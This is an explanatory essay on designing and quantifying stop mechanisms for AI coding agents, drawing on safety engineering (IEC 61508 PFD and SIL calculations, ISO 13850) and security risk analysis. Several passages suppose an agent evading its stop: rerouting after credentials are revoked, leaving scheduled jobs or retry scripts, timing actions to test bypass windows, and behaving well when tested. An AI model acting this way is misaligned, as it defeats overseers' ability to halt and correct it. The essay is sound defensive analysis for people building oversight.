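# Safety engineering and security engineering for stop mechanisms when the hazard can adapt

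## What safety engineering and security engineering each assume

Safety engineering aims to keep technical systems from causing harm by accident. Railways, aircraft, chemical plants and power stations depend on it. Security engineering protects systems from people who try to damage, misuse or rob them, and most of it today concerns computers. Engineers in both fields build mechanisms that stop things, such as emergency brakes and circuit breakers in safety, and account lockouts after too many wrong passwords in security.

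Companies that run AI agents also need stop mechanisms. An AI agent is a program built around an AI model, usually a language model, that works through a task in many steps, running commands and using other software. Its stop mechanism includes everything needed to halt it on demand, from detection and decision to the halting action and confirmation that the agent has halted. Designers can draw on safety engineering or security engineering, which give different advice because they rest on different assumptions. Johnson and Kelly (2019) compare these assumptions in *An Assurance Framework for Independent Co-assurance of Safety and Security*. Safety engineers assume that accidents come from random and unintentional failures and that the operator is benevolent. Security engineers assume they face intelligent attackers whose methods change quickly. Safety certification also requires engineers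 to explain openly why a system is safe, and Johnson and Kelly point out that this explanation gives an attacker a blueprint of the system's weak points.

### The basic terms

A *hazard* is a state or source that can lead to harm under some conditions, whether or not anyone intends it, such as a loose carpet on a staircase. A *failure* is the loss of a required function, and engineers distinguish random failures from systematic ones. When the bulb above the stairs burns out, the failure is random. Wear causes it, and nobody can predict exactly when it will happen, though anyone with enough bulbs can measure the average rate. If the light is on a timer that switches it off after twenty seconds, and the climb takes thirty, the failure is systematic. The design causes it, so it recurs whenever the same conditions do, and replacing the timer with another of the same model doesn't fix it. Software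 failures are systematic because programs don't wear out.

Accidents can also happen when no part is broken. In *A New Approach to Engineering for Safety and Security*, Leveson describes an Airbus A320 landing at Warsaw. The aircraft's software correctly blocked the thrust reversers in flight. But when the plane hydroplaned on the wet runway, the software did not register that it had landed, and the pilots could not turn the reversers on before the plane ran off the end. In another of her cases, a Navy pilot tried to fire a dummy missile at the aircraft in front of him as part of a planned test. An antenna was in the way, so the software followed its rule to substitute a better-placed missile, which was live. Both accidents could be called systematic failures of the whole design. Leveson argues that an engineer who checks the parts one by one will not find such failures.

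*Hazard analysis* is the systematic search for the ways a system can reach a harmful state. In the house, it means imagining a walk on the stairs and asking at every step how somebody could fall, even when the bulb and the timer both work. Analysts using Leveson's method, STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), look for unsafe commands and missing feedback as well as broken parts.

Security has a parallel set of terms. A *threat* is the possibility that somebody acts against something worth protecting, such as a burglary, and the burglar is the *threat source*. An *adversary* is a threat source that chooses its actions in response to the defence, in order to defeat it. A thief who tries every door handle in the street hardly qualifies, but he becomes an adversary once he has watched a house for a week, noticed that the hall light comes on at exactly seven every evening, and concluded that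 the owners are away and have left it on a timer.

A *threat model* states which threat sources the analysts assume, what those sources can reach, know and do, and what must be protected. The owners have a threat model if they decide to guard the jewellery against strangers who can reach the ground-floor windows, but not against the neighbour with the spare key. Excluding the neighbour matters as much as including the strangers, because nobody will build a defence against the neighbour.

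### A coding agent and its stop mechanism

A hypothetical company runs a coding agent on rented servers. The agent reads the company's source code, writes changes and runs tests, often for hours with nobody watching each step. For this work it holds credentials, which are the passwords and digital keys for the code repository and the cloud account.

The stop mechanism begins with a monitor, a program that reads the record of the agent's actions and alerts a duty engineer when they look wrong. The engineer decides whether to stop the agent. If so, the halting action revokes the agent's credentials, blocks its network traffic and ends its process on the server. No single measure is enough, because an agent without credentials can still compute, one without a network can still damage the files on its own machine, and many servers run supervising software that restarts whatever stops. The last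 step is to check that nothing continues, because the agent may have started a second process or scheduled a job for later.

According to the US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a typical autonomous machine consists of sensors, decision logic, communications and actuators. The stop mechanism has a similar layout, except that a person makes the decision. It can fail in all the ways the staircase can. The disk in the monitor's server may die, which is a random failure. The alarm rule may have a gap, so that one type of harmful command never triggers it, which is a systematic failure. The mechanism can also fail when nothing has broken. Suppose the monitor raises the alarm, the engineer responds within a minute, the process ends and the check finds no process running, but a job that the agent scheduled an hour earlier starts at midnight. The check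 missed the job because whoever specified the check was thinking only of running processes.

### Accident against intent, system against environment

Most engineers distinguish safety from security by intent. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, apply this distinction to AI and explain it with a message that Alice sends to Bob. Noise on the line may corrupt the message *m*, so Alice attaches a checksum, a short number *S* = CRC(*m*) that anyone can compute from the text. Bob computes the checksum of what he received and compares the two. This catches noise, but not deliberate changes by Eve, who can compute a new checksum for the altered text. To detect Eve's changes, Alice needs a message authentication code, *S* = MAC(*m*, *k*), which depends on the text and on a secret key *k* that only she and Bob hold. Both checks test whether the message has changed, but only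 the second works when the source of the change can take the check into account.

The same difference affects how useful past records are as evidence. Kriaa (2016), in a thesis on industrial control systems, observes that accidental hazards stay fairly stable over time, so records of earlier accidents remain a reliable guide. Attacks depend on the attacker's profile, skills and motivation, and security specialists do not all accept describing them with probabilities. Ruault, Kolski and colleagues (2016), in *Résilience intégrée de la sécurité et de la sûreté des systèmes*, argue that nobody can prove a system secure because nobody can know every attack strategy in advance, so people can at best reach a level of confidence they judge sufficient. The coding agent's owners can learn a good deal about next year's monitor crashes from a year of crash records. They can learn much less about future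 break-ins from a year without one, since nobody may have tried.

The meanings of "safety" and "security" vary by language and industry. German and Spanish each use one word for both ideas, as Kriaa notes, and electrical engineers mean something different by "security" than nuclear engineers do. *The SEMA referential framework* (Piètre-Cambacédès and Chaudet, 2010) reviewed existing definitions and compared usage in the power grid, nuclear power generation and telecommunications. SEMA stands for system, environment, malicious and accidental, which form two distinctions. The first is between accident and malice. The second is between danger that the system poses to its environment (safety) and danger that the environment poses to the system (security). Some writers use only the second distinction. Bieder and Pettersen Gould, in *The Coupling of Safety and Security*, contrast the risks intrinsic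 to hazardous industries with threats from outside.

Often both lines give the same answer. A leaking tank is an accident that spreads outward, and a hacker is a malicious outsider working inward. The disagreements come in the remaining two combinations, which the coding agent's company could also meet:

| | From the environment to the system | From the system to the environment |
|---|---|---|
| **Accident** | A power cut at the hosting company takes the monitor down | The agent misreads an instruction and deletes a customer's records |
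| **Malice** | An outsider steals the agent's credentials | An employee uses the agent to copy customers' data for sale |

Classifying by intent makes the power cut a safety matter and the dishonest employee a security matter, while classifying by direction reverses both. *A Model-based Approach to Interdependency between Safety and Security in ICS* (Li and Hankin, 2015) summarises SEMA with malice as the deciding factor in doubtful cases. In that summary, safety deals with accidents that may damage the environment, and security deals with attacks that may harm the system, the environment or both.

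Safety and security measures can also undermine each other. In a hypothetical pipeline that Li and Hankin analyze, the stop mechanism must shut off both the pump and the valve when a pressure sensor gives an abnormal reading. When an attacker jams the connections that the primary protection relies on, a backup still shuts the pipeline down. In a further scenario, a security patch accidentally blocks the backup as well, causing an accident. Conversely, safety measures can give attackers a way in. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026), a proposal for clarifying the Chinese word that covers both safety and security, lists remote diagnostic interfaces, emergency maintenance passwords and over-the-air update channels as examples. The coding agent's halting action is another, because someone trying to shut down the company's work would want a command that revokes credentials and cuts off a network.

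Some people drop the division. Leveson counts intentional losses as accidents in her general definition of safety. *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (2025) uses safety as the general term for preventing unacceptable outcomes, "whether accidental or adversarial", and reserves security for protecting the agent and its assets against attack. This choice of words is fine, but the designer still has the same practical problem, because the checksum fails against Eve whether it is classed as safety or security.

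### Why an AI agent is hard to place

Whether the agent is a safety problem or a security problem depends on where the designer draws the system's boundary. If the boundary includes everything the company installed, the agent is part of the system, and any damage it does to customers goes outward, which makes it a safety problem. But the stop mechanism's designer is concerned with the agent harming the stop mechanism, and both are inside that boundary. If the designer draws the boundary around the stop mechanism alone, the agent is part of the environment, and the same behaviour counts as a security problem.

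Intent doesn't settle which field's tools to use either. Lin and colleagues place misaligned objectives, meaning goals that differ from what the developers wanted, under safety, next to software bugs and specification errors. This is reasonable as an account of origins, since no malicious person put the goal there. But they separated safety tools from security tools because Eve can recompute the checksum. An agent that pursues the wrong goal and can read the monitor's alarm rules is in a position much like Eve's, whatever one thinks about its inner life. The tools that would work against it therefore come from security, even though the cause of the problem falls under safety.

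Ordinary software rarely raises this difficulty, because engineers can tell from its code what it will do. The Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University (SEI, 2026) contrasts the explicit logic and programmed rules of traditional software with AI models, which are statistical and learn from data. No programmer wrote a rule for what the coding agent does when it loses network access halfway through a task. The National Academies hold that safety analysis depends on correct and complete knowledge of all aspects of a system, and nobody has that knowledge of the agent. The agent also types commands into the company's systems, a role that safety engineers traditionally assume a benevolent operator fills. Whether a threat model should list the agent as a threat source depends on evidence about how agents behave.

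### Four degrees of response to a control

A designer can make some progress without deciding what the agent is by looking at how a hazard's behaviour changes when someone adds a control. An *adaptive hazard* is any hazard whose behaviour changes in this way, with or without intent. Adaptive hazards differ enough from one another to be worth separating.

A worn relay (an electrically operated switch) does not adapt to safeguards. If an engineer fits a protective device behind it, the relay keeps wearing out at the same rate, so last year's failure rate still holds this year. The same is true of the disk in the monitor's server.

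Bacteria respond by selection. An antibiotic kills the susceptible ones and the resistant ones multiply until the drug no longer works, without any bacterium intending it. Training can do this to an AI model, because it strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. If the developers of the coding agent lower its score each time the monitor raises an alarm, training favours behaviour that raises no alarms, which includes both good behaviour and bad behaviour that the monitor misses. The company could cause a milder version without any training if its engineers kept the settings under which runs finish and dropped those under which the monitor keeps interrupting. Selection works slowly, from one model version or round of settings to the next, so the monitor's measured detection rate goes out of date gradually, perhaps without anyone noticing.

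Working around an obstacle is faster and happens within a single task, in minutes. An agent instructed to make a set of tests pass may meet a blocked connection, treat it like any other error, and look for another route to the same result, as a driver takes a side street when a road is closed. How far it goes depends on what it can see and reach from where it is. The agent works around the stop mechanism only because the mechanism keeps it from finishing the task.

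In deliberate opposition, an agent aims to defeat the stop mechanism, like a burglar who cuts the alarm wire before touching the window. Such an agent would be an adversary in the full sense. It might prepare long before any *demand*, the engineering term for an occasion when the stop mechanism is needed. It might also behave well whenever it detected a test, in which case good test results would be weak evidence of what would happen in a real demand.

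An agent that is only finishing its task and one that is opposing the stop mechanism can look identical to the duty engineer. In either case, the engineer might revoke a credential and find the agent reaching the same server by another path three minutes later. The difference hardly affects the immediate decision, since a network block that the agent cannot lift holds against both. It does affect how far the engineer should trust the records from the quiet weeks before. An agent that was only finishing its task had no reason to hide anything, so those records are probably a fair sample of its behaviour. If the agent was opposing the stop mechanism, they may show only what it allowed the monitor to see.

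## Calculating how reliably a stop mechanism works against random failure

An engineer can use the average rate of random failures, such as a dead disk in the monitor's server, to calculate a stop mechanism's *probability of failure on demand* (PFD), the chance that it does not work when needed. The usual framework is IEC 61508, a standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) for electrical, electronic and programmable safety systems, such as emergency shutdown systems and railway signals. The standard uses PFD as its main measure for equipment that sits idle until something goes wrong.

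### From a failure rate to a PFD

Failures affect the PFD differently. A fault that halts the agent for no reason wastes time but is safe. A crash of the monitor's server is dangerous, but it triggers an alert within minutes and someone repairs it. The worst faults disable the mechanism without any visible sign. For example, if the command to end the agent's process travels over a network card used for nothing else and that card burns out, nobody notices until someone tries to stop the agent. Engineers call this a dangerous undetected failure and write its rate per hour as λ.

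The coding agent example assumes λ = 2×10⁻⁶ hidden failures per hour, or one in about 57 years. This rate covers the hardware of one *channel*, which is one complete path from the monitor to the halting action. All numbers in the example are illustrative, but this rate is plausible for industrial equipment. The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024), a training presentation from an industry group, uses 2.1×10⁻⁶ per hour for a shutdown valve and the parts that drive it.

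Hidden faults stay hidden until a demand or a *proof test*, a periodic test that reveals them. Once a year the company gives the agent a harmless job, triggers the alarm on purpose and follows the stop through to the end. The interval T is therefore 8,760 hours. Just after a test the PFD is close to zero. After *t* hours it has climbed to about λ*t*, because a fault could have appeared at any time since the test, and the next test brings it back down. (The exact value is 1 − e^(−λ*t*), which is almost the same while λ*t* is small.) Plotted over several years, the PFD looks like the teeth of a saw, and the average height of a tooth is half its peak:

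average PFD ≈ λT/2 = (2×10⁻⁶ × 8,760)/2 ≈ 0.0088

This means the channel is broken without anybody knowing for an average of 77 hours a year. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using RBD* (reliability block diagrams), use the same rate and test interval and find that about 56 yearly tests pass before the first hidden failure. A company with one stop mechanism will probably never see such a failure, so it cannot measure λ on its own equipment and has to use a figure from somebody with much more of that equipment.

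IEC 61508 groups PFDs into four bands called *safety integrity levels* (SILs):

| Level | Average PFD | Risk reduction (1/PFD) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 |

A PFD of 0.0088 is near the weak end of the band for level 2 and corresponds to a risk reduction factor of about 114. If the company needs to stop its agent once every two years, the single channel will fail to stop it about once every 230 years.

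These bands apply only when demands are rare. *Calculation of PFH*, by Rausand and Lundteigen, puts systems that face more than one demand a year in a separate class, rated by dangerous failures per hour. Level 2 in that class requires a rate below 10⁻⁶ per hour, so the same channel, with a rate of 2×10⁻⁶, would reach only level 1. A company that halts its agent every week should use the hourly measure.

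### What a second channel adds

The obvious improvement is a second channel, identical to the first, with its own monitor, server and path to the halting action. Either channel can stop the agent alone. If the two fail independently, the chance that both are down *t* hours after a test is (λ*t*)², and the average over the year is (λT)²/3, or about 0.0001. (Squaring the 0.0088 would give a slightly better number, but a wrong one. The company tests both channels on the same day, so both are at their worst together, just before the next test.)

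Two identical channels seldom fail independently. Both servers may stand in a room that overheats, or both network cards may come from the same bad batch. A *common-cause failure* is one event that disables several redundant parts together, and engineers write β for the share of a channel's failures that come from such events. With β at 5%, the calculation becomes:

average PFD ≈ ((1 − β)λT)²/3 + βλT/2 ≈ 0.00009 + 0.00044 ≈ 0.00053

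This result falls in the band for level 3 and is more than sixteen times better than one channel, but the common-cause term makes up 83% of it. Lundteigen and Rausand get a similar share, about 87%, for a group of three channels of which two must work, with a β of 10%. The share is high because redundancy squares the independent part, which was already small, and leaves the shared part unchanged. The pair behaves like two independent channels connected in series with a third component that has no backup.

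A third identical channel cuts the independent part to about a millionth and does nothing about the rest. Other changes to the two-channel design do more:

| Design | Average PFD |
|---|---|
| One channel, yearly test | 0.0088 |
| Two identical channels, β = 5%, yearly test | 0.00053 |
| Three identical channels, β = 5%, yearly test | 0.00044 |
| Two channels, β = 5%, test every six months | 0.00024 |
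| Two channels, β = 1%, yearly test | 0.00019 |

The row for three channels somewhat understates the benefit of the third channel, because IEC 61508 adjusts β when there are more than two. But even if the adjustment halved β, the PFD would be 0.00022, which is still level 3 and only slightly better than the 0.00024 the company could get by testing two channels twice a year. The company could lower β itself by putting the second channel on different hardware with a different hosting provider.

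The calculated PFD depends heavily on β, which usually gets less attention than it deserves. The 61508 Association complains that engineers typically take the most conservative values without evaluating their own system. This errs on the safe side, but it hides the benefit of separating the channels, because the calculated PFD is the same whether or not they are separated.

### Adding up the whole mechanism

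A stop mechanism works only if detection, decision and halting all work, so when the stages' probabilities of failure on demand (PFDs) are small, the total PFD is approximately their sum. In the 61508 Association's worked example, a system with three pressure sensors, a controller and two shutdown valves protects a plant against excess pressure. The valves account for 0.00105 of the total PFD of 0.00129, so better sensors would hardly reduce it. Anyone improving a stop mechanism should first find out which stage contributes most to the total.

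In the coding agent's case this may well be the duty engineer. The figure of 0.00053 covers only hardware, and both channels depend on the engineer's decision. If the engineer missed one alarm in a hundred, the total failure probability would rise to about 0.0105, which is level 1, and extra hardware could not bring it below 0.01.

The calculation has also assumed that a proof test finds every hidden fault. The 61508 Association estimates that a typical valve test finds 85% of them. The test checks that the valve closes and how fast, but not whether the closed valve leaks. Adjusting β for the three sensors and allowing for faults that the tests miss lowers the risk reduction in the pressure example from 777 to 295. A test of the coding agent's stop is similarly incomplete if it checks only whether the main process has ended.

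Yokogawa's *Effects on PFDavg due to changes during the operational lifetime* gives a formula for this, in which faults that no test finds accumulate over the equipment's whole life instead of over one test interval. If the company's test finds 90% of hidden faults and the equipment runs for ten years, the single channel's PFD rises from 0.0088 to 0.017, which is level 1. The two-channel PFD roughly doubles, from 0.00053 to 0.0010, which is on the border between levels 2 and 3. The rest of the example uses the simpler figure of 0.00053.

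### What the stop has to do

A PFD has no meaning until somebody specifies what counts as working. IEC (2022), an overview of the standard, separates a safety function's *functionality* from its *integrity*. The functionality might be that a valve opens within two seconds when the pressure reaches 2.6 bar, and the integrity is how reliably it does so. For the coding agent, the functionality might be that all of the agent's processes have stopped and all of its credentials have stopped working within one minute of the engineer's command.

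ISO 13850, published by the International Organization for Standardization as *Safety of machinery* (2015), is the general standard for how emergency stops on machines must function. A single human action must start the stop, which must be available at all times and override every other function of the machine. It must not impair other protective functions, such as fire suppression. Once activated, the stop stays in force until a person deliberately resets it. No start command may take effect before then, and the reset itself must not start the machine.

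Most of this also applies to the coding agent. The company's halting action has three parts (revoking credentials, blocking the network and ending the process), and one button should trigger them all. Under the rule on restarting, the supervising software that restarts stopped processes must obey the stop too, and when the engineer later restores the credentials, the agent should stay off until somebody starts it. ISO also says that each emergency stop should cover the whole machine unless there is a good reason for it to cover less. For the agent, the whole machine includes its additional processes and the jobs it has scheduled for midnight.

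ISO also requires a design that lets a person press the button without first thinking about the consequences. This is harder for software, because an engineer who fears that a sudden stop will leave a customer's database half written will hesitate, perhaps long enough to matter. The designer has to remove that fear in advance, for example by making sure the database can undo incomplete changes.

IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop, which Schneider Electric explains in *What are the 3 stop categories according to EN60204-1?* A category 0 stop cuts the power to the moving parts immediately. A category 1 stop keeps the power on while the machine comes to a controlled halt, then cuts it. A category 2 stop brings the machine to a halt and leaves the power on. According to the clause reproduced in a manual from the motor manufacturer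 JVL, an emergency stop must be category 0 or 1, and a risk assessment determines which.

An agent's nearest equivalent to power is its ability to act through its processes, network access and credentials. Removing all three at once corresponds to a category 0 stop. In a category 1 stop, the agent might get thirty seconds to finish writing a file, then lose all three whether or not it has finished. Asking the agent to pause while it keeps its credentials resembles a category 2 stop, which does not qualify as an emergency stop for machinery.

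ISO allows an emergency stop to complement other safeguards but not to replace them. By the same reasoning, a good stop mechanism does not justify giving the agent credentials it does not need.

### Faults that have no failure rate

None of the arithmetic above applies to a gap in the monitor's alarm rule. The rule does not wear out, so it has no failure rate λ. A second monitor with the same rule misses the same commands. IEC 61508 classes all software failures as systematic.

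*IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling* argues, contrary to some engineers, that statistics can be used to analyze software. A program that fails on a certain input will always fail on it, but the inputs may arrive at random, and then so do the failures. It is therefore reasonable to ask what share of demands the software will get wrong. The paper also shows that this share is different from the standard's average PFD, which measures the fraction of time a system is unavailable. Software that is running whenever a demand arrives has an average PFD of zero, even if it then does the wrong thing. For example, the monitor with the gap in its rule can run all year without downtime and still miss every harmful command of one type.

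IEC 61508 deals with systematic faults by setting requirements for how the work is done. Developers must follow a *safety lifecycle*, which runs from the concept and specification through design, validation and operation to later modifications, with requirements for each phase and for the competence of the people involved. Omron's *How do the requirements of IEC 61508 change* notes that the requirements are stricter at higher levels. A component also receives a rating for the quality of its design process, called its *systematic capability*, and the lowest component rating limits the level that the whole function can claim. A PFD of 0.00053 is therefore not enough on its own for the coding agent's two channels to earn level 3. The company cannot claim that level if it wrote the monitor in a hurry and never reviewed the alarm rule.

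Some evidence supports the emphasis on process. IEC cites a study by HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, of 34 incidents involving control systems in chemical plants and machinery. The primary cause was the specification in 44% of incidents, design and implementation in 15%, and changes made after the system entered service in 20%. The sample is small and provides no direct evidence about AI agents. Still, a company that spends its whole budget on a second server is probably protecting itself against random failure, the less likely kind.

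The process requirements cannot provide a measurement. A level 3 claim for hardware rests partly on counted failures, while the same claim for software means that people took the amount of care the standard's committee considers appropriate for level 3. This seems a sensible way to handle something nobody knows how to count in advance, but it is weaker evidence, and the shared label makes the difference easy to forget.

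### What the number assumes

Lundteigen and Rausand interpret the average PFD as both the chance that the system cannot respond to a demand and the fraction of time it is down. The two are equal only if failures do not depend on when demands occur. The single channel is down for 77 of the year's 8,760 hours, so its chance of failing on demand is 0.0088 if a demand is no more likely in those 77 hours than in any others. This assumption is reasonable when a network card burns out and the agent does not know about it, but it fails when demands tend to come while the mechanism is down.

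IEC 61508 was not written to cover someone causing failures on purpose. In *Inadequate risk analysis might jeopardize the functional safety of modern systems*, Hänninen, Hansson and colleagues (2018) observe that functional safety standards protect against failures and some foreseeable misuse, but not against intentional abuse. The third edition will not change this much. The 61508 Association expects it in early 2027 (*Standards Development*). A draft, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), clarifies how the standard applies to artificial intelligence and security, but limits the related requirements to the hazard and risk analysis and otherwise refers readers to outside guidance.

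The formulas also assume that past failure rates predict future ones. They use a constant λ, taken from equipment that other people ran in other places, and treat the mechanism as good as new after each test. These assumptions are usually accurate enough for disks and network cards that are replaced before they get old. They are less suited to the monitor's software, because every change produces a new program, and the old program's record is weak evidence of how the new one will behave.

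## Recalculating when the hazard can respond to the stop mechanism

The two-channel stop mechanism has a PFD of 0.00053 if random faults are the only thing that can disable it. But the coding agent can interfere with it too, for example by working around a network block. Write *q* for the share of demands in which the agent acts on the stop mechanism, with or without intent, and *s* for the chance that it succeeds when it does. A stop now fails if a hidden fault has already disabled the mechanism, or if the mechanism works and the agent gets past it:

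chance of failure on demand = PFD + (1 − PFD)*qs*

Take *q* = 0.02 and *s* = 0.25, so that the agent interferes in one demand out of fifty and succeeds in a quarter of those. Both values are illustrative, and a real company would have to replace them with measurements of its own agent. The result is:

0.00053 + 0.99947 × 0.02 × 0.25 ≈ 0.0055

That is ten times the baseline, and it moves the mechanism from the level 3 band to the level 2 band, although the hardware is as reliable as before. Even an agent that acts on the mechanism in one demand out of 470 doubles the chance of failure when *s* is 0.25.

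### What better hardware still achieves

The improvements that worked well against random faults do little here:

| Design | Random faults only | With *q* = 0.02, *s* = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| One channel, yearly test | 0.0088 | 0.0138 |
| Two identical channels, β = 5%, yearly test | 0.00053 | 0.0055 |
| Three identical channels, β = 5%, yearly test | 0.00044 | 0.0054 |
| Two channels, β = 5%, test every six months | 0.00024 | 0.0052 |
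| Two channels, β = 1%, yearly test | 0.00019 | 0.0052 |

The second channel is still worth having, but a third identical one lowers the total chance of failure by less than 2%. Whatever gets the agent past one channel also gets it past an exact copy, so *s* stays at 0.25 however many copies the company installs. Even if the hardware never failed, the total would still be 0.005. If the company instead kept the two channels as they are and lowered *s* to 0.05, the total would fall to 0.0015.

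One way to lower *s* is to make the second channel work differently from the first. If the agent had to defeat each separately, with a 0.25 chance of success each time, *s* would be 0.25² = 0.0625 and the total about 0.0018. This is probably optimistic, because it assumes the two attempts are independent. An agent that has got past one channel may have found something, such as a credential, that helps it get past the other.

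The value of *s* also depends on how many attempts the agent gets. If it can try four times before anyone notices, and each try has an independent 0.25 chance of success, then *s* is 1 − 0.75⁴, or about 0.68. The chance of failure rises to 0.014, which is level 1. Noticing the first failed attempt quickly therefore helps far more than adding a third server.

Stopping the agent more often also gives it more opportunities to interfere, whereas random faults, such as a network card burning out, occur at the same rate regardless. If the engineer stops the agent once a week, the company should expect 52 × 0.02 × 0.25 = 0.26 defeated stops a year, or about one every four years.

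### Average and worst case

If the company bypasses both channels for eight hours a year while engineers test them, the average PFD rises by 0.0009 (8/8,760), from 0.00053 to about 0.0014. On paper, this is a modest increase to accept for a good test, but a hazard that waits for those hours will face no protection.

Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, describe an attacker who strikes only on days when the chance of success is at least *p*. A patient attacker sets *p* close to 1 and waits longer. The chance that an attack succeeds, given that it occurs, therefore depends on the attacker's patience as much as on the defence, so analysts cannot calculate it from the defence alone.

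The coding agent can have the same effect without patience in the human sense. If it has left a script that retries a blocked connection every ten minutes, the script will get through within ten minutes of the bypass starting. If this kind of timing puts just one demand in a hundred inside the eight hours of bypass, the average chance of failure rises from 0.0014 to about 0.011.

Judging designs by their worst hours can reverse their order:

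| Design | Average PFD | PFD in the worst hours |
|---|---|---|
| Two channels, both bypassed during an eight-hour yearly test | 0.0014 | 1 |
| One channel, never bypassed | 0.0088 | 0.018 |
| Two channels, bypassed for eight hours each, one after the other | 0.00055 | 0.018 |

On average, the first design is six times better than a single channel that the company never bypasses, but in its worst hours it is more than fifty times worse than the single channel just before a test, when that channel's PFD is 0.018. Testing the two channels one after the other is best on average and no worse than the single channel in the worst hours, and it only requires the engineers to work a longer afternoon. Designers who look only at the average have little reason to do this, since the difference between 0.0014 and 0.00055 seems small.

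A planned bypass is more of a problem in this respect than a hidden fault, because it is usually recorded in a calendar that a coding agent may well be able to read.

### Choosing the design whose worst case is least bad

A designer guarding against random failure picks the design with the lowest expected loss, which is the sum of each possible event's loss multiplied by its probability. If the hazard can respond, the designer can instead use the *minimax* rule, which is to work out the largest expected loss the hazard could cause under each design and pick the design where that loss is smallest. In symbols, if *L*(*d*, *a*) is the expected loss when the designer chooses design *d* and the hazard takes action *a*, the designer chooses *d* to minimise the maximum of *L*(*d*, *a*) over all actions *a*.

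Draeger and Hahndel (2017), in *Simulation-based Unified Risk Assessment for Safety and Security*, show how the two rules fit into one calculation. They simulate a system and represent its possible histories as a tree that branches wherever more than one thing could happen next. Each path through the tree has a probability and an amount of damage, and for accidents the total risk is the sum of probability times damage over all paths. Where an attacker decides what happens next, they instead give probability 1 to the continuation with the highest risk and 0 to all the others. Where the defender decides, they give probability 1 to the continuation with the lowest risk. They work this out only for a system in which the two sides' decisions determine everything that happens, and they refer readers to game theory for systems that combine decisions with chance.

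Minimax has two weaknesses when applied to a stop mechanism. If the hazard can do anything, every design is certain to fail in the worst case, so minimax cannot be used to rank designs until a threat model limits what the hazard can do. Minimax also assumes that the hazard seeks the greatest damage. For an agent that is only trying to finish its task, the calculation therefore overstates the danger, perhaps by a lot, and the company could spend money guarding against a case that nobody would bring about.

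### The dispute over probabilities for intelligent opponents

Security analysts argued about products like *qs* long before anyone needed to stop an AI agent. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Department of Homeland Security adopted methods for rating terrorism risk that rest on a simple formula:

risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

Threat is the probability of an attack, vulnerability is the probability that the attack succeeds, and consequence is the resulting loss. The first two correspond to *q* and *s*. The formula belongs to probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), a family of methods that engineers first developed for nuclear reactor accidents.

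In *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"*, Cox (2008) objected that the three factors are correlated, that their values are subjective and ambiguous, and that the risk scores do not show how best to divide a budget. He proposed a two-level model instead, in which the defender predicts the attacker's best response to each possible defence, then chooses the defence that does best after that response.

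Ezell and colleagues defended the formula in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* (2010). According to Brown and Cox, the paper's position is that expected consequences are a useful first indicator of terrorism risk. Ezell and colleagues reasoned that every probability depends on what the analyst currently knows, whether it concerns terrorists, earthquakes or machines, so they saw "no fundamental difference" between the cases.

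Brown and Cox replied with counterexamples. In one, experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. An attacker who knows the ranking avoids the top two because the defender will have prepared for them, avoids the bottom two as too hard, and carries out the middle one, so the ranking is wrong because he read it. Another attacker, less sure of his own judgement, picks whichever attack the experts ranked as most likely to succeed, which makes any ranking correct, even a randomly generated one.

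Keeping the analysis secret doesn't solve the problem, as a further example shows. An attacker can choose plan A, which has a 30% chance of success, or plan B, which has a 60% chance. A successful attack kills a million people. The defender can either protect heavily against one plan, which cuts the deaths from it to 100,000, or protect lightly against both, which cuts the deaths from either to 200,000. The obvious prediction is that the attacker chooses B, so the defender should protect heavily against B. But if the attacker can find out in advance whether B would work, there is a 40% chance that he learns it wouldn't and turns to A. The expected number of deaths follows from Brown and Cox's figures:

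| Defence | Attacker learns nothing more | Attacker can check B | Attacker can check both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy protection against B | 60,000 | 180,000 | 342,000 |
| Light protection against both | 120,000 | 144,000 | 144,000 |

(The last column assumes, as Brown and Cox do, that the attacker picks A when both would work.) Heavy protection against B is better only if the attacker learns nothing. A defender who doesn't know what the attacker can find out should use minimax again and choose light protection against both, because its worst case is 144,000 deaths instead of 342,000.

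Brown and Cox also draw a more doubtful lesson from this example, that a better-informed attacker may be less of a threat because he gives up on attacks he can see would fail. When he can check both plans, the chance of an attack falls from 1 to 0.72, but every attack he makes succeeds, so the chance of a successful attack rises from 0.6 to 0.72.

In the last example, historical records make the wrong attack look like the priority for defence. Attacks of type A have succeeded 46% of the time and attacks of type B only 11%, but the attackers know that their elite members have mostly tried A and their ordinary members mostly B. Elite members succeed 50% of the time with A and about 91% with B, while ordinary members succeed 5% of the time with A and 10% with B. B works better for both groups, and strengthening the defences against A would push the attackers towards B. The coding agent's company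 could make the same mistake with its logs if the capable model versions have mostly tried one way around the monitor and the weaker versions another. The success rates would then depend more on which versions tried each method than on where the monitor is weak.

Ezell answered in a letter, and *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (Brown and Cox, 2011) rebuts it point by point. Ezell objected that toy examples do not show that the alternatives would work at full scale, and that intelligence analysts already account for the terrorists' knowledge when they estimate probabilities. Brown and Cox respond that a single counterexample refutes a general claim, and that analysts cannot account for what they don't know. Ezell also pointed to a US military system for forecasting political crises, with targets of 80% accuracy and 70% precision. Brown and Cox quote an evaluation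 of that system, which found that naive models could come close to those targets by mostly assuming that whatever was happening would continue. Such models missed every start and end of a conflict. Similarly, at *q* = 0.02, a prediction that the coding agent would never interfere with its stop mechanism would be right in 98% of demands.

Both sides are partly right. Cox and Brown are right that the probability of an attack depends on the defence and on what the attacker knows, whereas a failure rate is nearly a fixed property of the system. The analyst therefore has to recalculate the probability of an attack for each design. The table of designs above keeps *q* and *s* the same in every row, which is reasonable for showing that identical hardware doesn't help, but the table would be a poor basis for choosing between designs that the agent experiences differently.

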